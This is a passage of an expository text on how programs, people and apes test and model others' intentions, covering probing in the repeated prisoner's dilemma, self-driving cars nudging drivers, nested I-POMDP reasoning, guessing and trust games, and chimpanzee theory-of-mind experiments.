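Some programs, unlike TESTER, hold a model of the other player and work out during the match which move would reveal most about that player. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines such a model as a function that takes in some of what has happened so far and returns a prediction about the other player. The prediction might be a next move, a label such as "aggressive", or a goal. Programmers often write these models as separate parts of the program, so anyone who reads the code can see what the program represents without guessing from its behaviour.

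### Probing an opponent who may hold a grudge

Some early programs of this kind played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, combined a program that learns a model of its opponent with a method for exploring how the opponent behaves. The resulting program beat programs that didn't adapt and programs that learned by trial and error from their payoffs, and exploring improved its scores significantly.

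A simple way to explore is to make an occasional random move, but this can change how the opponent plays as well as reveal something about it. A program that defects at random in 1% of rounds has a 63% chance of defecting at least once in 100 rounds, and a single defection ends cooperation with a player that responds by defecting in every later round.

In *How to Explore your Opponent's Strategy (almost) Optimally*, Carmel and Markovitch (1998) replaced random exploration with look-ahead. Their program keeps several candidate models of the opponent, each with a probability. It scores each move by how much the move should add, in the long run, to the program's payoff and to its knowledge of the opponent. In their experiments, this worked better than other ways of exploring.

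Suppose the program is looking ahead against an opponent that has cooperated so far, with about 100 rounds left and nobody knowing which will be the last. The opponent may be an unconditional cooperator, a tit for tat player or a player that defects permanently after a single defection. The program can keep cooperating, or it can defect once, cooperate while it waits for the reaction, and then adapt. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its totals are as follows.

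| Opponent | Keep cooperating | Defect once, then adapt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 498 | +198 |
| Tit for tat | 300 | 299 | −1 |
| Never forgives | 300 | 102 | −198 |

If the program gives these opponents probabilities of 10%, 85% and 5%, the probe is worth about 9 points. If it gives them 10%, 80% and 10%, the probe loses 0.8 points on average, so the program should not probe. TESTER would defect in both cases. Learning the opponent's type for free would be worth 20 points in either case. The gap between that figure and the probe's value is the harm done by probing, which the usual formula for the value of information leaves out.

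Carmel and Markovitch represented opponents as finite automata, devices with a few internal states, a move for each state, and rules for switching between states. Tit for tat, for example, needs two states. An automaton describes the opponent's behaviour but not its goals, so a program that uses one is a behaviour-model tester, even if it chooses its probes cleverly.

Prentner (2020), in *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a behaviour model with cruder probes. His program, PREDICTOR, estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, then calculates two rounds ahead. Suppose it predicts that the opponent will cooperate this round, and that the chance of cooperation next round is 1 if PREDICTOR cooperates now but 1/8 if it defects. Cooperating now and defecting next round scores 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting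 twice scores an expected 5 + 5/8 + 7/8 = 6.5, so PREDICTOR cooperates.

PREDICTOR learns its four probabilities partly by playing at random at the start of each match. In one tournament it did this for the first 20 of 200 rounds and still came first of ten, with 2.547 points a round against 2.494 for a forgiving version of tit for tat. Playing at random lost it few points in that field, because none of the nine opponents would punish an early defection for the rest of the match. Prentner writes that the program "appears to be 'sentient'", since it cooperates with some opponents and exploits others, which it does using four numbers and a short calculation.

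### What safe exploration costs

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because the possibilities multiply: each round of a prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so ten rounds can unfold in more than a million ways. Albrecht and Stone describe a shortcut that Georgios Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier proposed in 2003, in which a program considers how the next response would change its beliefs and then plans as if it would learn nothing more.

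The shortcut can reject a good probe. If the probabilities in the example are 10%, 82% and 8%, the probe is worth about 3 points. But the first retaliation doesn't distinguish tit for tat from a player that never forgives. A program that plans as if it will learn nothing after that retaliation calculates that it would keep cooperating with the unforgiving player for the rest of the match, so the probe appears to lose nearly 5 points.

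Another approach is to limit how badly a program can do. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* presents a method that keeps a set of possible opponent strategies that very probably includes the real one. With high probability, the program's expected payoff stays above the minimax payoff, the amount it could secure against the worst possible opponent. This guarantee protects a program from being exploited, but not from provoking an opponent that would have kept cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1 point a round. The program that provoked the unforgiving player in the table scored 102 points in 100 rounds, so it met this standard while losing about two-thirds of what it could have scored.

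Albrecht and Stone list safe exploration among the field's open problems and say it had received little attention in almost twenty years. Neighbouring fields such as experimental design usually assume that the downside of a query is known beforehand, but a program facing an unfamiliar opponent also has to learn how badly that opponent will react to being probed.

### A car that edges over to see who is watching

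A model of goals can make predictions about situations for which there are no records. Albrecht and Stone describe a 2009 method by Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner that infers a person's goal by finding which goals would make the observed actions efficient. If the kitchen is to the left and the printer is to the right, a colleague who turns left probably wants the kitchen, because turning left would be a detour on the way to the printer. The method can be applied even in a building with no records of which way people turn.

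Most programs of this sort only watch people, and are designed on the assumption that those people don't know they are being watched. Related work changes the surroundings so that people's goals become clear sooner, for example by moving the printer so that the two routes separate at the office door. This counts as a test here because a designer arranges the choice to reveal the person's goal.

In 2016 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues developed a method that lets a self-driving car test whether a human driver in the next lane is attentive. The method assumes that the driver is pursuing goals, such as making progress without a collision, and that an attentive driver responds to the car's movements while a distracted one may not. The car repeatedly plans a short way ahead and chooses the movements that score best on a combination of its ordinary driving reward and the expected reduction in its uncertainty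 about the driver.

Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted, and that an attentive driver would slow down for a nudge nine times in ten and a distracted one twice in ten. Nudging towards the lane would remove about 0.40 bits of uncertainty on average, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Staying put would remove none, since both drivers would carry on. If a nudge lowers the driving reward by 0.2 and the car counts a bit as worth 1, the car should nudge. Once it is 95% sure that the driver is attentive, another nudge would remove only 0.09 bits, so the car should stop nudging.

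The nudge came from the car's calculation, not from a programmer's instruction to edge over, because the two kinds of driver would respond to it differently. Sadigh and colleagues found that a car that probed estimated the driver's state significantly better than one that only watched, both in simulations and in a study with people using a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the probes were informative, but weaker evidence on whether they would be acceptable on a road, where the people being tested haven't agreed to take part.

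The scoring also has a flaw, which Albrecht and Stone hint at when they describe the trade-off as heuristic. A bit of information earns the same bonus whether or not it could affect what the car does next. A car about to leave at the next exit would have no use for knowing whether its neighbour was attentive, but it could still collect the bonus by nudging. The look-ahead program in the prisoner's dilemma avoids this because a probe is worth only what it adds to later payoffs.

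Albrecht and Stone also classify the method as one that assumes that the other party's behaviour is fixed and that the factors behind it are known. If a driver looks up from a phone halfway through the nudge, the first assumption fails, and the car may treat evidence about two different states as evidence about one.

### Friend or foe

Attention is easier to test than trustworthiness, since distracted drivers don't usually try to pass as attentive. Pretending to be trustworthy is central to the board game Avalon. In the five-player version, two players are secretly spies. The players repeatedly vote on who should go on a mission, and any spy who goes can sabotage it or let it succeed, so each mission is partly a test of the people sent on it.

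An ordinary loyal player knows that two of the other four players are spies, which leaves six possible pairs. If two of those four go on a mission and one of them sabotages it, the two who stayed behind can't both be spies, so five pairs remain. If those pairs are equally probable, each player who went is a spy with probability 3/5, up from 1/2, and each who stayed behind with probability 2/5. A successful mission is harder to interpret because a spy may have let it succeed in order to look loyal. How strongly it suggests that the players who went are loyal depends on how often a spy would do that.

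DeepRole, which Jack Serrino and colleagues presented in 2019, keeps probabilities over the possible assignments of roles and works out how a player in each role would act, using neural networks trained by playing against itself. In online games with mixed groups of people and programs, it did better than human players both as a partner and as an opponent. It did so without talking to the other players, although conversation is a large part of how people play.

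DeepRole models spies as taking account of how their actions will look to the others, so its model is nested in an important sense. But it models a capable player of each role rather than the particular person at the table. If a shy player voted oddly out of nerves, DeepRole would treat the vote as strategic. The results also don't show how much DeepRole chose teams for what it would learn from them, because a team that is likely to win can also be likely to reveal a spy.

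In 2019, Samuele Vinanzi and colleagues built a model of trust for a humanoid robot, based on an experiment in developmental psychology. The robot looks for a hidden sticker with advice from informants, who are either helpers who point to the right place or trickers who point to the wrong one. For each informant, the robot learns a small network of probabilities that links what the informant believes to what the informant says. It then follows the advice of helpers and does the opposite of what trickers advise. Its results matched those of children in the original experiment.

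The robot attributes beliefs to people, which puts it above the behaviour model, though simply counting each person's right and wrong suggestions would lead to much the same choices in this task. The experimenters, not the robot, decided that it would hear a series of suggestions and find out whether each was right. The robot therefore illustrates judging trustworthiness without choosing how to test it.

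A program can also track a quantity called trust without modeling its partner. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, studied players that subtract the number of a partner's defections from the number of its cooperative moves. Once the difference reaches a threshold, the player cooperates without checking the partner's move, except in occasional rounds chosen at random. If the player checks in a quarter of rounds, a partner that cooperates up to the threshold and then defects goes undetected for four rounds on average. The trusting players can still do better than tit for tat when checking lowers their payoff enough. They test by a fixed rule, since their random checks follow from a setting in the program.

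### Models inside models

If self-driving cars have a reputation for backing off, a driver who sees one edging over might carry on without slowing down, expecting it to give way.

Suppose that 30% of drivers are distracted, 35% are attentive and expect the car to come in, and 35% are attentive and expect it to back off. Only the drivers who expect it to come in will slow down. If a driver carries on, a car that assumes every attentive driver slows will assign a probability of 100% to the driver being distracted. A car that also models what drivers expect of it will assign a probability of 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. It might then choose a different probe, such as a tap on the horn, which should get a glance from an attentive driver whatever the driver expects.

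The second car could also predict that if it nudges and then backs off, other drivers will learn to ignore its nudges. The first car can't predict this because it has no model of how drivers form their view of it.

The best-known mathematical framework for this kind of reasoning is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi published in 2005. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent can't see the whole state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates those probabilities as it observes more. An I-POMDP adds models of the other agents to the state. A self-driving car might then assign a probability to "the road is wet, and the other driver is attentive and expects me to back off".

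Albrecht and Stone describe two kinds of these models. A sub-intentional model maps what has happened to the probabilities of the other agent's actions, while an intentional model is a complete decision problem with its own beliefs, including beliefs about the first agent. To predict an attentive driver, the car has to solve the driver's decision problem, which requires solving the problem the driver thinks the car is facing. This nesting has to end, so at the lowest level an agent treats everyone else as random disturbance in its surroundings, which leaves an ordinary problem that existing methods can solve. The car then uses each solution to solve the level above until it can choose its own action.

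The number of problems to solve grows quickly with depth. If each agent considers three models of the other at every level, a chain three levels deep contains 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 problems, and one five levels deep contains 363. With ten models at every level, the totals are 1,110 and 111,110. The number of models also grows with each round. The car usually can't tell what the driver has noticed, so each model of the driver splits into one version for every possible observation. With two possible observations a round, three models become 3,072 after ten rounds. Researchers have reduced the computation by grouping models that lead to the same behaviour, following a random sample of beliefs, and ignoring branches that are unlikely to affect the decision.

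Deep recursive reasoning may rarely be needed. Albrecht and Stone report that Colin Camerer and colleagues fitted a model of recursive reasoning to a large collection of data on human play and found an average depth of about 1.5. Harmen de Weerd and colleagues had programs play games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors and found no significant benefit beyond a depth of two.

But an agent that reasons to a fixed depth can be exploited, because it assumes that it reasons one level further than the agent it is modelling. Rosenschein and Dayan, with several co-authors, point out that an opponent with a deeper model can behave in ways that the shallower agent is bound to misread. They argue that this weakness can't be removed directly, since it follows from the logic of nested models. Their remedy, ℵ-IPOMDP, adds an alarm that goes off when the opponent's behaviour doesn't fit what the agent's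 models predict, so the agent can recognise that it is being deceived without understanding how. It then stops relying on those models and switches to a separate policy meant to deter the deceiver with a credible threat.

The remedy resembles what a sensible person does when a stranger's offer seems too good to be true. It requires only some idea of how strangers normally behave and a willingness to walk away, not a deeper model of the stranger.

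### Telling an accident from an intention

So far the tester has seen the other party's response correctly, but in practice a partner who meant to cooperate may fail to by accident. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built an agent for a prisoner's dilemma in which each intended move has a fixed chance of flipping before anyone sees it. The agent treats the partner's intention as hidden and the move as evidence about it.

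Suppose that one move in ten flips, and that before the round the agent is 95% sure that its partner means to cooperate. If it then sees a defection, the probability that the defection was an accident is

0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

so it should probably let the matter pass. If it had been only 90% sure, an accident and a deliberate defection would be equally probable. The agent doesn't need a built-in rule about how forgiving to be, because the amount of forgiveness follows from the noise and from what it has learned about this partner.

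The agent also chooses moves partly for what they will reveal. Its score for a move includes the expected payoff and what the move would reveal about the partner's current intention and about how the partner responds to events. Against tit for tat with 10% noise, information about the partner's responses became important between about the 15th and 25th rounds, when cooperating was much more informative than defecting. The agent's chance of cooperating rose to about 0.9. It soon learned how the partner behaved, then kept cooperating for the payoff alone.

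An observer would have had trouble spotting this test because the agent ran it by being nice, and people tend to notice probes that are provocations, like TESTER's defection or the car's nudge. Mahadew and Shock could identify it because they could read each part of the agent's score separately. They also report that the agent's advantage disappears when they remove the terms for information, so the probing contributed to its success.

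That advantage depended on the partner. Over 30 runs of 5,000 rounds at each noise level, the agent generally did better against tit for tat than a simpler agent that took every move at face value, although the two did equally well at 25% noise. Against a partner that repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, the simpler agent scored slightly higher because it started exploiting the partner sooner.

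The agent's worst results came against a copy of itself. With 5% noise, the two copies cooperated more than a pair of the simpler agents did. Between 10% and 15% noise, their rate of mutual cooperation fell to about a quarter, and their scores fell below those of the simpler pair. An accident leads one copy to suspect hostility and retaliate. The retaliation is deliberate, so the other copy is right to read it as hostile, and each becomes less willing to excuse the next defection. Looking further ahead makes this worse in one respect. An agent that gives its partner's goodwill a 90% chance of lasting each round gives it only a 48% chance of lasting seven, so over that span it expects hostility even before anything has gone wrong.

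This agent infers what its partner meant to do, but not the reason. An intention to defect is still a fact about the partner's next move, so the agent does only a little more than a plain behaviour model. The agent in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) goes further by inferring its partner's disposition, including how strongly the partner reciprocates and how much weight the partner gives to the agent's results. Uncertainty about that weight can make some moves more attractive to the agent because they would help reveal it.

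The same study separates predicting a partner from caring about one. A setting called λ fixes how much weight the agent gives to its partner's payoff, from 0 for complete selfishness to 1 for complete selflessness. Learning about the partner did not make selfish agents noticeably more cooperative. Two agents sustained cooperation when both gave enough weight to each other's payoffs, but when the weights were very unequal, the more selfish agent exploited the other.

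Concern alone is risky, as a single round shows. Against a cooperator, the agent values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − λ), so it cooperates when λ is above 0.4. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 5λ and defecting at 1, so it cooperates when λ is above 0.2. This kind of concern therefore makes the agent cooperate more readily with defectors than with cooperators. A machine that cares about others may still need to test whether they can be trusted. It may also be good at such testing without being trustworthy itself.

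### Who supplied the test?

A serious objection to crediting any of these machines with strategic reasoning is that their designers did the reasoning. Sadigh and colleagues decided that drivers are either attentive or distracted, specified what each type wants, and made the car value finding out which type it faces. The car then did the calculations. On this view, Gladstein likewise did TESTER's reasoning about opponents.

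The reply is that the car's designers did not program the nudge, whereas Gladstein wrote the defection into TESTER. The car's planner can therefore change its test when circumstances change, if it is told about them, which neither TESTER nor the trained lookup table could do. Suppose most cars acquire automatic brakes, so that a distracted driver's car slows for a nudge nine times in ten, as often as an attentive driver's does. A nudge would then no longer help the car tell the two kinds of driver apart. A planner given the new figure would immediately stop nudging and look for another action that would draw different responses from them.

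The reply is convincing about the choice of test. But someone still has to give the planner the list of types, and either give it the new figure or let it collect one. Suppose an aggressive driver sees the nudge and speeds up to close the gap. If the car's model includes only attentive and distracted drivers, and counts speeding up as a failure to slow down, the probability it assigns to the driver being distracted rises from 50% to 89%. The car may then wait for the driver to look up, which won't help.

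More data would not necessarily correct the mistake. As Albrecht and Stone note, Bayes' rule compares the models on the list with one another but does not test whether any of them is right, so a program can become certain of the least bad model. They describe programs that compare a model's predictions with what the other party does and reject the model if the two differ too much. A program that has rejected every model can fall back on a cautious policy. Inventing the missing type is harder, although some programs can learn a new behaviour model when no existing one fits.

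How much of a test a machine devised itself is also separate from how rich its model of the other party is. The car attributes goals to drivers, but its designers had to give it a bonus for reducing uncertainty before it would probe. The look-ahead program in the grudge example attributes no goals to anyone and needs no bonus. It decides whether to defect based purely on what the test's result would be worth in later rounds. The program therefore has a better claim to have worked out for itself that testing was worthwhile, even though the car has the better model of the other party.

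## Experiments that separate reasoning from a rule

We can check whether the probing car represents other drivers' goals by reading its code. We can't inspect a person or a chimpanzee this way, and the internals of many machines are hardly easier to interpret. An observer who has only behaviour to go on can still change the circumstances in which a subject tests others and see whether its tests change too.

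### Six changes to one test

Suppose a machine hands out parcels in the lobby of a block of flats. Some callers have come for their own parcels and others are thieves. The machine asks each caller who sent the parcel, which residents usually know and thieves usually don't, and keeps the parcel if the answer is wrong.

An experimenter makes one change at a time and tells the machine about it. The table shows what each of the four grades of tester should do with the next caller.

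| Change | Fixed rule | Behaviour model | Model of goals and beliefs | Nested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders' names go up on a public noticeboard | Asks as before | Asks as before until enough thieves have passed | Asks something that isn't on the board | Asks something that isn't on the board |
| A trolley that answers at random comes instead of a person | Asks as before | Asks until the answers turn out to predict nothing | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |
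| Each question takes five minutes while a queue builds up | Asks as before | Asks only if the answer is worth the wait | Asks only if the answer is worth the wait | Asks only if the answer is worth the wait |
| The machine must hand over the parcel whatever the answer | Asks as before | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |
| A sign tells callers that they will have to name the sender | Asks as before | Asks as before until more thieves pass | Asks as before | Asks something the sign doesn't mention |
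| The experimenter forbids questions about the sender | Has no test | Uses another question if it has records for one | Works out what a resident would know and a thief wouldn't | Does the same, and avoids questions that thieves would expect or residents would resent |

Making the questions slower or the answers irrelevant can only distinguish a machine following the fixed rule from the other three grades, which can all work out the value of information. Even a machine that has to hand over the parcel whatever the answer might still ask, either to learn about later callers or to let thieves in the queue see it asking. To rule out both reasons, the experimenter should use the last caller of the last day, with nobody else in the lobby.

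The noticeboard, trolley and ban experiments distinguish a machine that models only callers' behaviour from one that models their goals and beliefs. The sign experiment is meant to identify a nested model, which includes callers' expectations of the machine, because the sign changes only those expectations.

A behaviour model eventually adapts, so the timing of the response matters. Suppose the machine has records of 200 thieves, 30% of whom named the sender, and that 90% of thieves can name the sender once the names are public. If the machine averages over its whole record, the average won't reach 60%, the rate at which the taxi driver's question became worthless, until another 200 thieves have called. If it averages over only the last 20 thieves, about ten more will be enough. An observer who arrives after that will see that the machine has dropped a useless question, but won't be able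 to tell why.

### Guessing what other people will guess

Economists face a similar problem when they study people. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 students to write down a number from 0 to 100. In some groups, whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won 20 marks, about $13.

The level-k scale describes how far a player reasons in such a game. A level 0 player doesn't think about the others and picks at random, or picks 50 because it is in the middle. A level 1 player expects the others to average 50 and guesses 50 × 2/3, or about 33. A level 2 player expects the others to be at level 1 and guesses 33 × 2/3, or 22. Level 3 gives 15, and guesses at higher levels approach 0, the only equilibrium.

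In the first round, nobody guessed 0. Almost half the guesses were close to the level 1 or level 2 number, and at most one in ten were at level 3 or beyond. The average was about 37, so the best guess would have been about 25. A student who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium would have lost to one who stopped at level 2.

Nagel also varied the fraction. The average first guess was 27 when the target was half the average, and 60 when it was four-thirds of the average. The students made these guesses before seeing any results, so they couldn't have learned by trial and error which numbers do well with which fraction.

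The later rounds are weaker evidence of deep reasoning, even though the guesses were lower, because everyone had seen the previous average. When the target was half the average, more than half of the guesses were below 1 by the fourth round, but the most common guess was still only about two steps below the previous average. Nagel found that a simple adjustment explained these rounds better. Students who had aimed too high relative to the previous average usually aimed lower the next time, and those who had aimed too low usually aimed higher. This accounted for about 73% of the changes students made after a round they hadn't won.

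A guess of 33 doesn't show that a player has thought about other people's reasoning, because it is also the right guess if the other numbers are drawn at random. A guess of 22 is better evidence, but it doesn't show how many steps the player can reason, since someone who could reason ten steps ahead would also guess 22 if she expected everyone else to stop at one. An experimenter can rule out low expectations of others as the explanation by telling players that they face computers programmed to reason perfectly.

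### Watching what people look up

Two players can also make the same choice for different reasons. In the game below, a player chooses a row and an opponent chooses a column at the same time. The player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 1 | 3, 5 |

The opponent does better with Right whichever row the player picks. A player who works this out will choose Bottom and get 3 instead of 1. But a player who simply dislikes risk will also choose Bottom, since it guarantees 3, so the choice alone doesn't show which kind of player made it.

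Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, hid the payoffs on a computer screen and recorded which ones people looked up before choosing. In the example, the cautious player needs only the first number in each cell, while the player who predicts the opponent's choice needs the second. Departures from the search pattern that equilibrium reasoning would require helped predict where people's choices would also depart from equilibrium.

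Players can't take account of an incentive they haven't looked at, so failing to look up the opponent's payoffs is strong evidence against strategic reasoning. Looking them up is weaker evidence for it, because a player might only want to see who will end up richer. That player would tend to compare the two payoffs within a cell, whereas a player predicting the opponent's choice would compare the opponent's payoffs across a row.

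Researchers could use a log of what the parcel machine consults in the same way. If the machine never checks the noticeboard, the noticeboard can't be why it changed its question.

### Changing somebody else's payoffs

In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) found a way to measure depth of reasoning from choices alone. Suppose Ann, Bill, Carla and Dan sit in a ring in that order. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's, so Ann's depends on Bill's choice and Dan's depends on Ann's. They play two versions of the game that differ only in Dan's payoffs. In each version, Dan has a different option that is best for him whatever Ann does.

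Dan can see from his own payoffs alone that he should switch. Carla has a reason to switch only if she expects Dan to. Bill has a reason only if he thinks that Carla expects Dan to switch, and Ann's reason requires one more step. The experimenter puts the same person in each of the four seats to see how many of these steps that person reasons through.

Kneeland classed 93% of her subjects as rational, in the sense that Dan has to be. She found that 71% also believed that others were rational, as Carla has to. 44% reasoned one step further, and 22% took the further step that Ann's seat requires. The method assumes that people who reason only a certain number of steps won't respond to payoffs further round the ring. Kneeland argues that this assumption is considerably weaker than those other designs need. Level-k analysis of the guessing game, for example, has to assume that reasoning starts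 from 50.

The measured depth still depends on the game. About 44% of people reasoned at least three steps in the ring game, but no more than a tenth of Nagel's students guessed at level 3 or beyond. That gap may come partly from what people believed about the other players. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that the choice of game can affect the result enough to invalidate it, and propose a new class of ring games to address this. People also appear to reason fewer steps when the best option has a zero among its payoffs and a low total, perhaps because they avoid such options without thinking about anyone else.

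A good way to test whether a machine reasons strategically is to change only the other party's payoffs. Suppose a machine hands out parcels, and one contains £200 in banknotes while another contains prescription glasses that cost £200 to replace. The machine loses the same amount if it gives either parcel to a thief. But a thief has no use for a stranger's glasses, so nearly everyone who asks for them will be genuine, and the machine can hand them over without asking questions. A machine that considers what thieves want could treat the two parcels differently the first time it handles them, while one that considers only its own losses would treat them alike.

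### Fitting models to trust games

Researchers can also estimate, without changing the game, which kind of reasoner would most probably have made a player's choices. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) did this in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, using records of 195 pairs playing a trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 points and chose how many to send to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee chose how much of it to return.

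The model, an interactive POMDP, has three settings for each player: how many layers of "what the other thinks of me" the player considers (the player's level), how many rounds ahead the player plans, and how much it bothers the player to come out ahead (guilt). If the investor sends all 20 points in the last round, keeping the whole 60 is worth 60 − 0.4 × 60 = 36 to a trustee with guilt of 0.4. Sharing equally is worth 30, so this trustee keeps everything. With guilt of 1, keeping everything is worth nothing, so the trustee shares.

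A trustee with guilt of 0.4 has a reason to conceal it in the early rounds. In simulations, such trustees who modelled the investor's view of them returned more than half at first and became greedy later. Investors at the lowest level were deceived almost until the end. Investors at level 2, whose model of the trustee allowed for this manipulation, stayed unsure and cut their investments soon after the trustee turned greedy. But a level 2 investor who planned only two rounds ahead lost out for almost the whole game against a trustee who planned seven, because the investor couldn't look far enough ahead to make much use of the right model.

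To check the method, Hula and colleagues simulated games between players whose settings they knew and tried to recover those settings from the moves. They recovered guilt reliably and slightly overestimated the trustees' levels. When the trustee was impulsive, they also tended to mistake investors who planned seven rounds ahead for investors who planned two, because planning further brings no advantage with such a partner. The method can therefore underestimate a player's reasoning when the other player's behavior makes further reasoning useless.

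In this game, an investor at level 1 behaves exactly like one at level 0, because the extra layer leads to the same predictions about the trustee. An earlier study had tried to distinguish the two from people's moves, which is impossible here.

The model fit real players better than chance, but the fit was far from close. Hula and colleagues sorted each move into one of five sizes, so random guessing would give the actual move a probability of 20%. Their figures imply that the fitted model typically gave it about 31%. A rule that simply repeated the player's last move might also beat chance, so it would be more informative to compare the model with the best such rule.

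Hula and colleagues acknowledge that a model with many types of partner and no nesting could in principle produce the same patterns. They prefer the nested model partly because its settings are easier to interpret, but that isn't evidence that it is true. Their stronger reason is that an earlier study found differences in brain activity between people whose play fitted high levels and people whose play fitted low ones.

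The fitted level also seems to depend on the partner. Investors who had briefly met the trustee before the game had lower fitted levels than investors with anonymous trustees, possibly because they worried less about deception. A low level may therefore mean that a player saw no need to think harder.

Experimenters can change whether people believe their partner is human without using a human partner. In *Social versus nonsocial visual cues of trustworthiness uniquely influence trust related behavior*, participants played two versions of a repeated trust game. Their partners were never human, but the instructions for one version led participants to believe they were. If people play differently in the two versions, they may be reasoning about the partner's mind, or they may just be polite to people out of habit.

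### The logical problem

Animals raise a further difficulty because experimenters can't tell a chimpanzee that the rules have changed. It has to find out by watching, and what it sees might be enough to explain what it does next without any reasoning.

In one series of experiments, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hid food between them. The low-ranking animal was more willing to go for the food if its rival hadn't watched. This may show that it knew what its rival knew, but Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argue in *Chimpanzee minds* that it could have followed a rule about behaviour, such as staying away from food that a dominant animal has faced. The experimenters then let one dominant chimpanzee watch and sent in a different one to compete for the food. Povinelli and Vonk answer that the low-ranking animal could still follow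 a rule, as long as the rule took into account which rival had faced the food.

Their argument applies beyond this example. A chimpanzee can't perceive knowledge directly, so it would have to infer what its rival knows from something visible, such as where the rival was looking. But if it can do that, it could also predict the rival's behaviour directly from the cue, without thinking about what the rival knows. This is known as the logical problem, and extra controls don't solve it if each one adds another visible cue.

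Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees form general ideas about behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what will happen next, rather than memorising a separate response to every situation. Such a behaviour model can be sophisticated and cope with many new cases. The parcel machine might likewise have a general rule against asking about anything written on a wall.

Call and Tomasello (2008) accept that a behavioural rule can explain almost any single experiment, but they point to the many different experiments that now investigate the same mental state, each with a problem new to the animals. A critic can always add another rule, but the list of rules grows with every experiment, while the claim that chimpanzees know what others see stays the same.

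### Looking through a barrier

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a different solution in 1998, and Povinelli and Vonk adapted it. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket and a blue bucket over her head and can see through only the blue one. She then begs for food from two people, one wearing each bucket. Povinelli and Vonk stipulate that the colour must be arbitrary and that she must never have seen anyone else act with either bucket. If she prefers the person in the blue bucket, she must be using her own experience of wearing it, because she has had no chance to learn how people wearing it behave.

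Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019, *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*) ran a version of this test, usually called the goggles test, with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape spent a few minutes with a cloth barrier. The barrier was opaque for 23 apes and see-through from close up for the other 24, but both kinds looked the same from a distance.

All the apes then watched the same video. A man watched someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then went behind the barrier. While he was there, the figure moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back, he reached towards a point between the boxes for six seconds while a camera tracked where the apes looked. Apes that had found the barrier opaque should expect him to try the first box, because he couldn't have seen the object leave it. Apes that had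 seen through the barrier should have no particular expectation.

The results partly supported this. Of the 30 apes that looked at either box, those in the opaque group spent relatively longer looking at the first box than those in the see-through group, a difference that chance would produce about 3 times in 100. But the groups did not clearly differ in which box they looked at first. Seven of 13 apes in the opaque group looked at the first box first, compared with six of 17 in the see-through group. The researchers had planned to use both measures, so a positive result on only one is modest evidence.

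Other results with this design are mixed. Kano and colleagues report that chimpanzees in earlier studies didn't choose to beg from a person whose mask they knew to be see-through. Chimpanzees competing for food did better, and tried to steal from behind a screen they knew to be opaque. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result. Attempts to repeat a related looking test with human adults and infants have mostly failed for the version of the story Kano and colleagues used. However, the apes' looking times agree with the results of *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

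Heyes had criticised a similar experiment with infants, suggesting that a see-through blindfold might have distracted them less than an opaque one, so they saw more of the story. Kano and colleagues checked for this and found that both groups of apes paid equal attention to the barrier and the boxes.

A harder objection is that an ape might learn only that the barrier blocks a line from the eyes to the object, and then apply a rule it already had, that people search where they last had a clear line to something. The ape wouldn't need to attribute any experience of seeing. Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't exclude this, and that the apes might track where somebody last encountered an object without having a full idea of belief. A test in which the man is wrong about what an object is, instead of where it is, might distinguish between these possibilities.

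The philosopher Andrews argues in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that the bucket test is open to Povinelli and Vonk's own criticism. She recommends giving animals a chance to look for an explanation of odd behaviour instead of testing whether they can predict it. This approach would suit testers well. If a resident of twenty years can't name the sender of her parcel, a behaviour model only lowers its estimate of how often residents pass the test. A machine looking for an explanation might ask her whether she was expecting a present.

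Povinelli later became more pessimistic. Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue, about their own experiment, that reasoning about what the animals could perceive would explain any result the experiment could have produced. Povinelli calls the approaches of comparative psychologists "doomed to failure" for a similar reason. But an explanation that fits every possible result gains no support from the actual one. Behaviour-reading becomes a serious rival only when somebody specifies in advance which cue the animal will use, so that an experiment can test it. The two groups in the goggles test watched the same video, so the test counts against the simple rule that people search where they last saw something, though not against the rule about clear lines.

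This last dispute matters less for the parcel machine. If the machine works out that a thief has a clear line of sight to a label and will use the information on it because he wants the parcel, it is arguably modelling his goals and beliefs, whether or not it understands what seeing is like.

### Combining the changes

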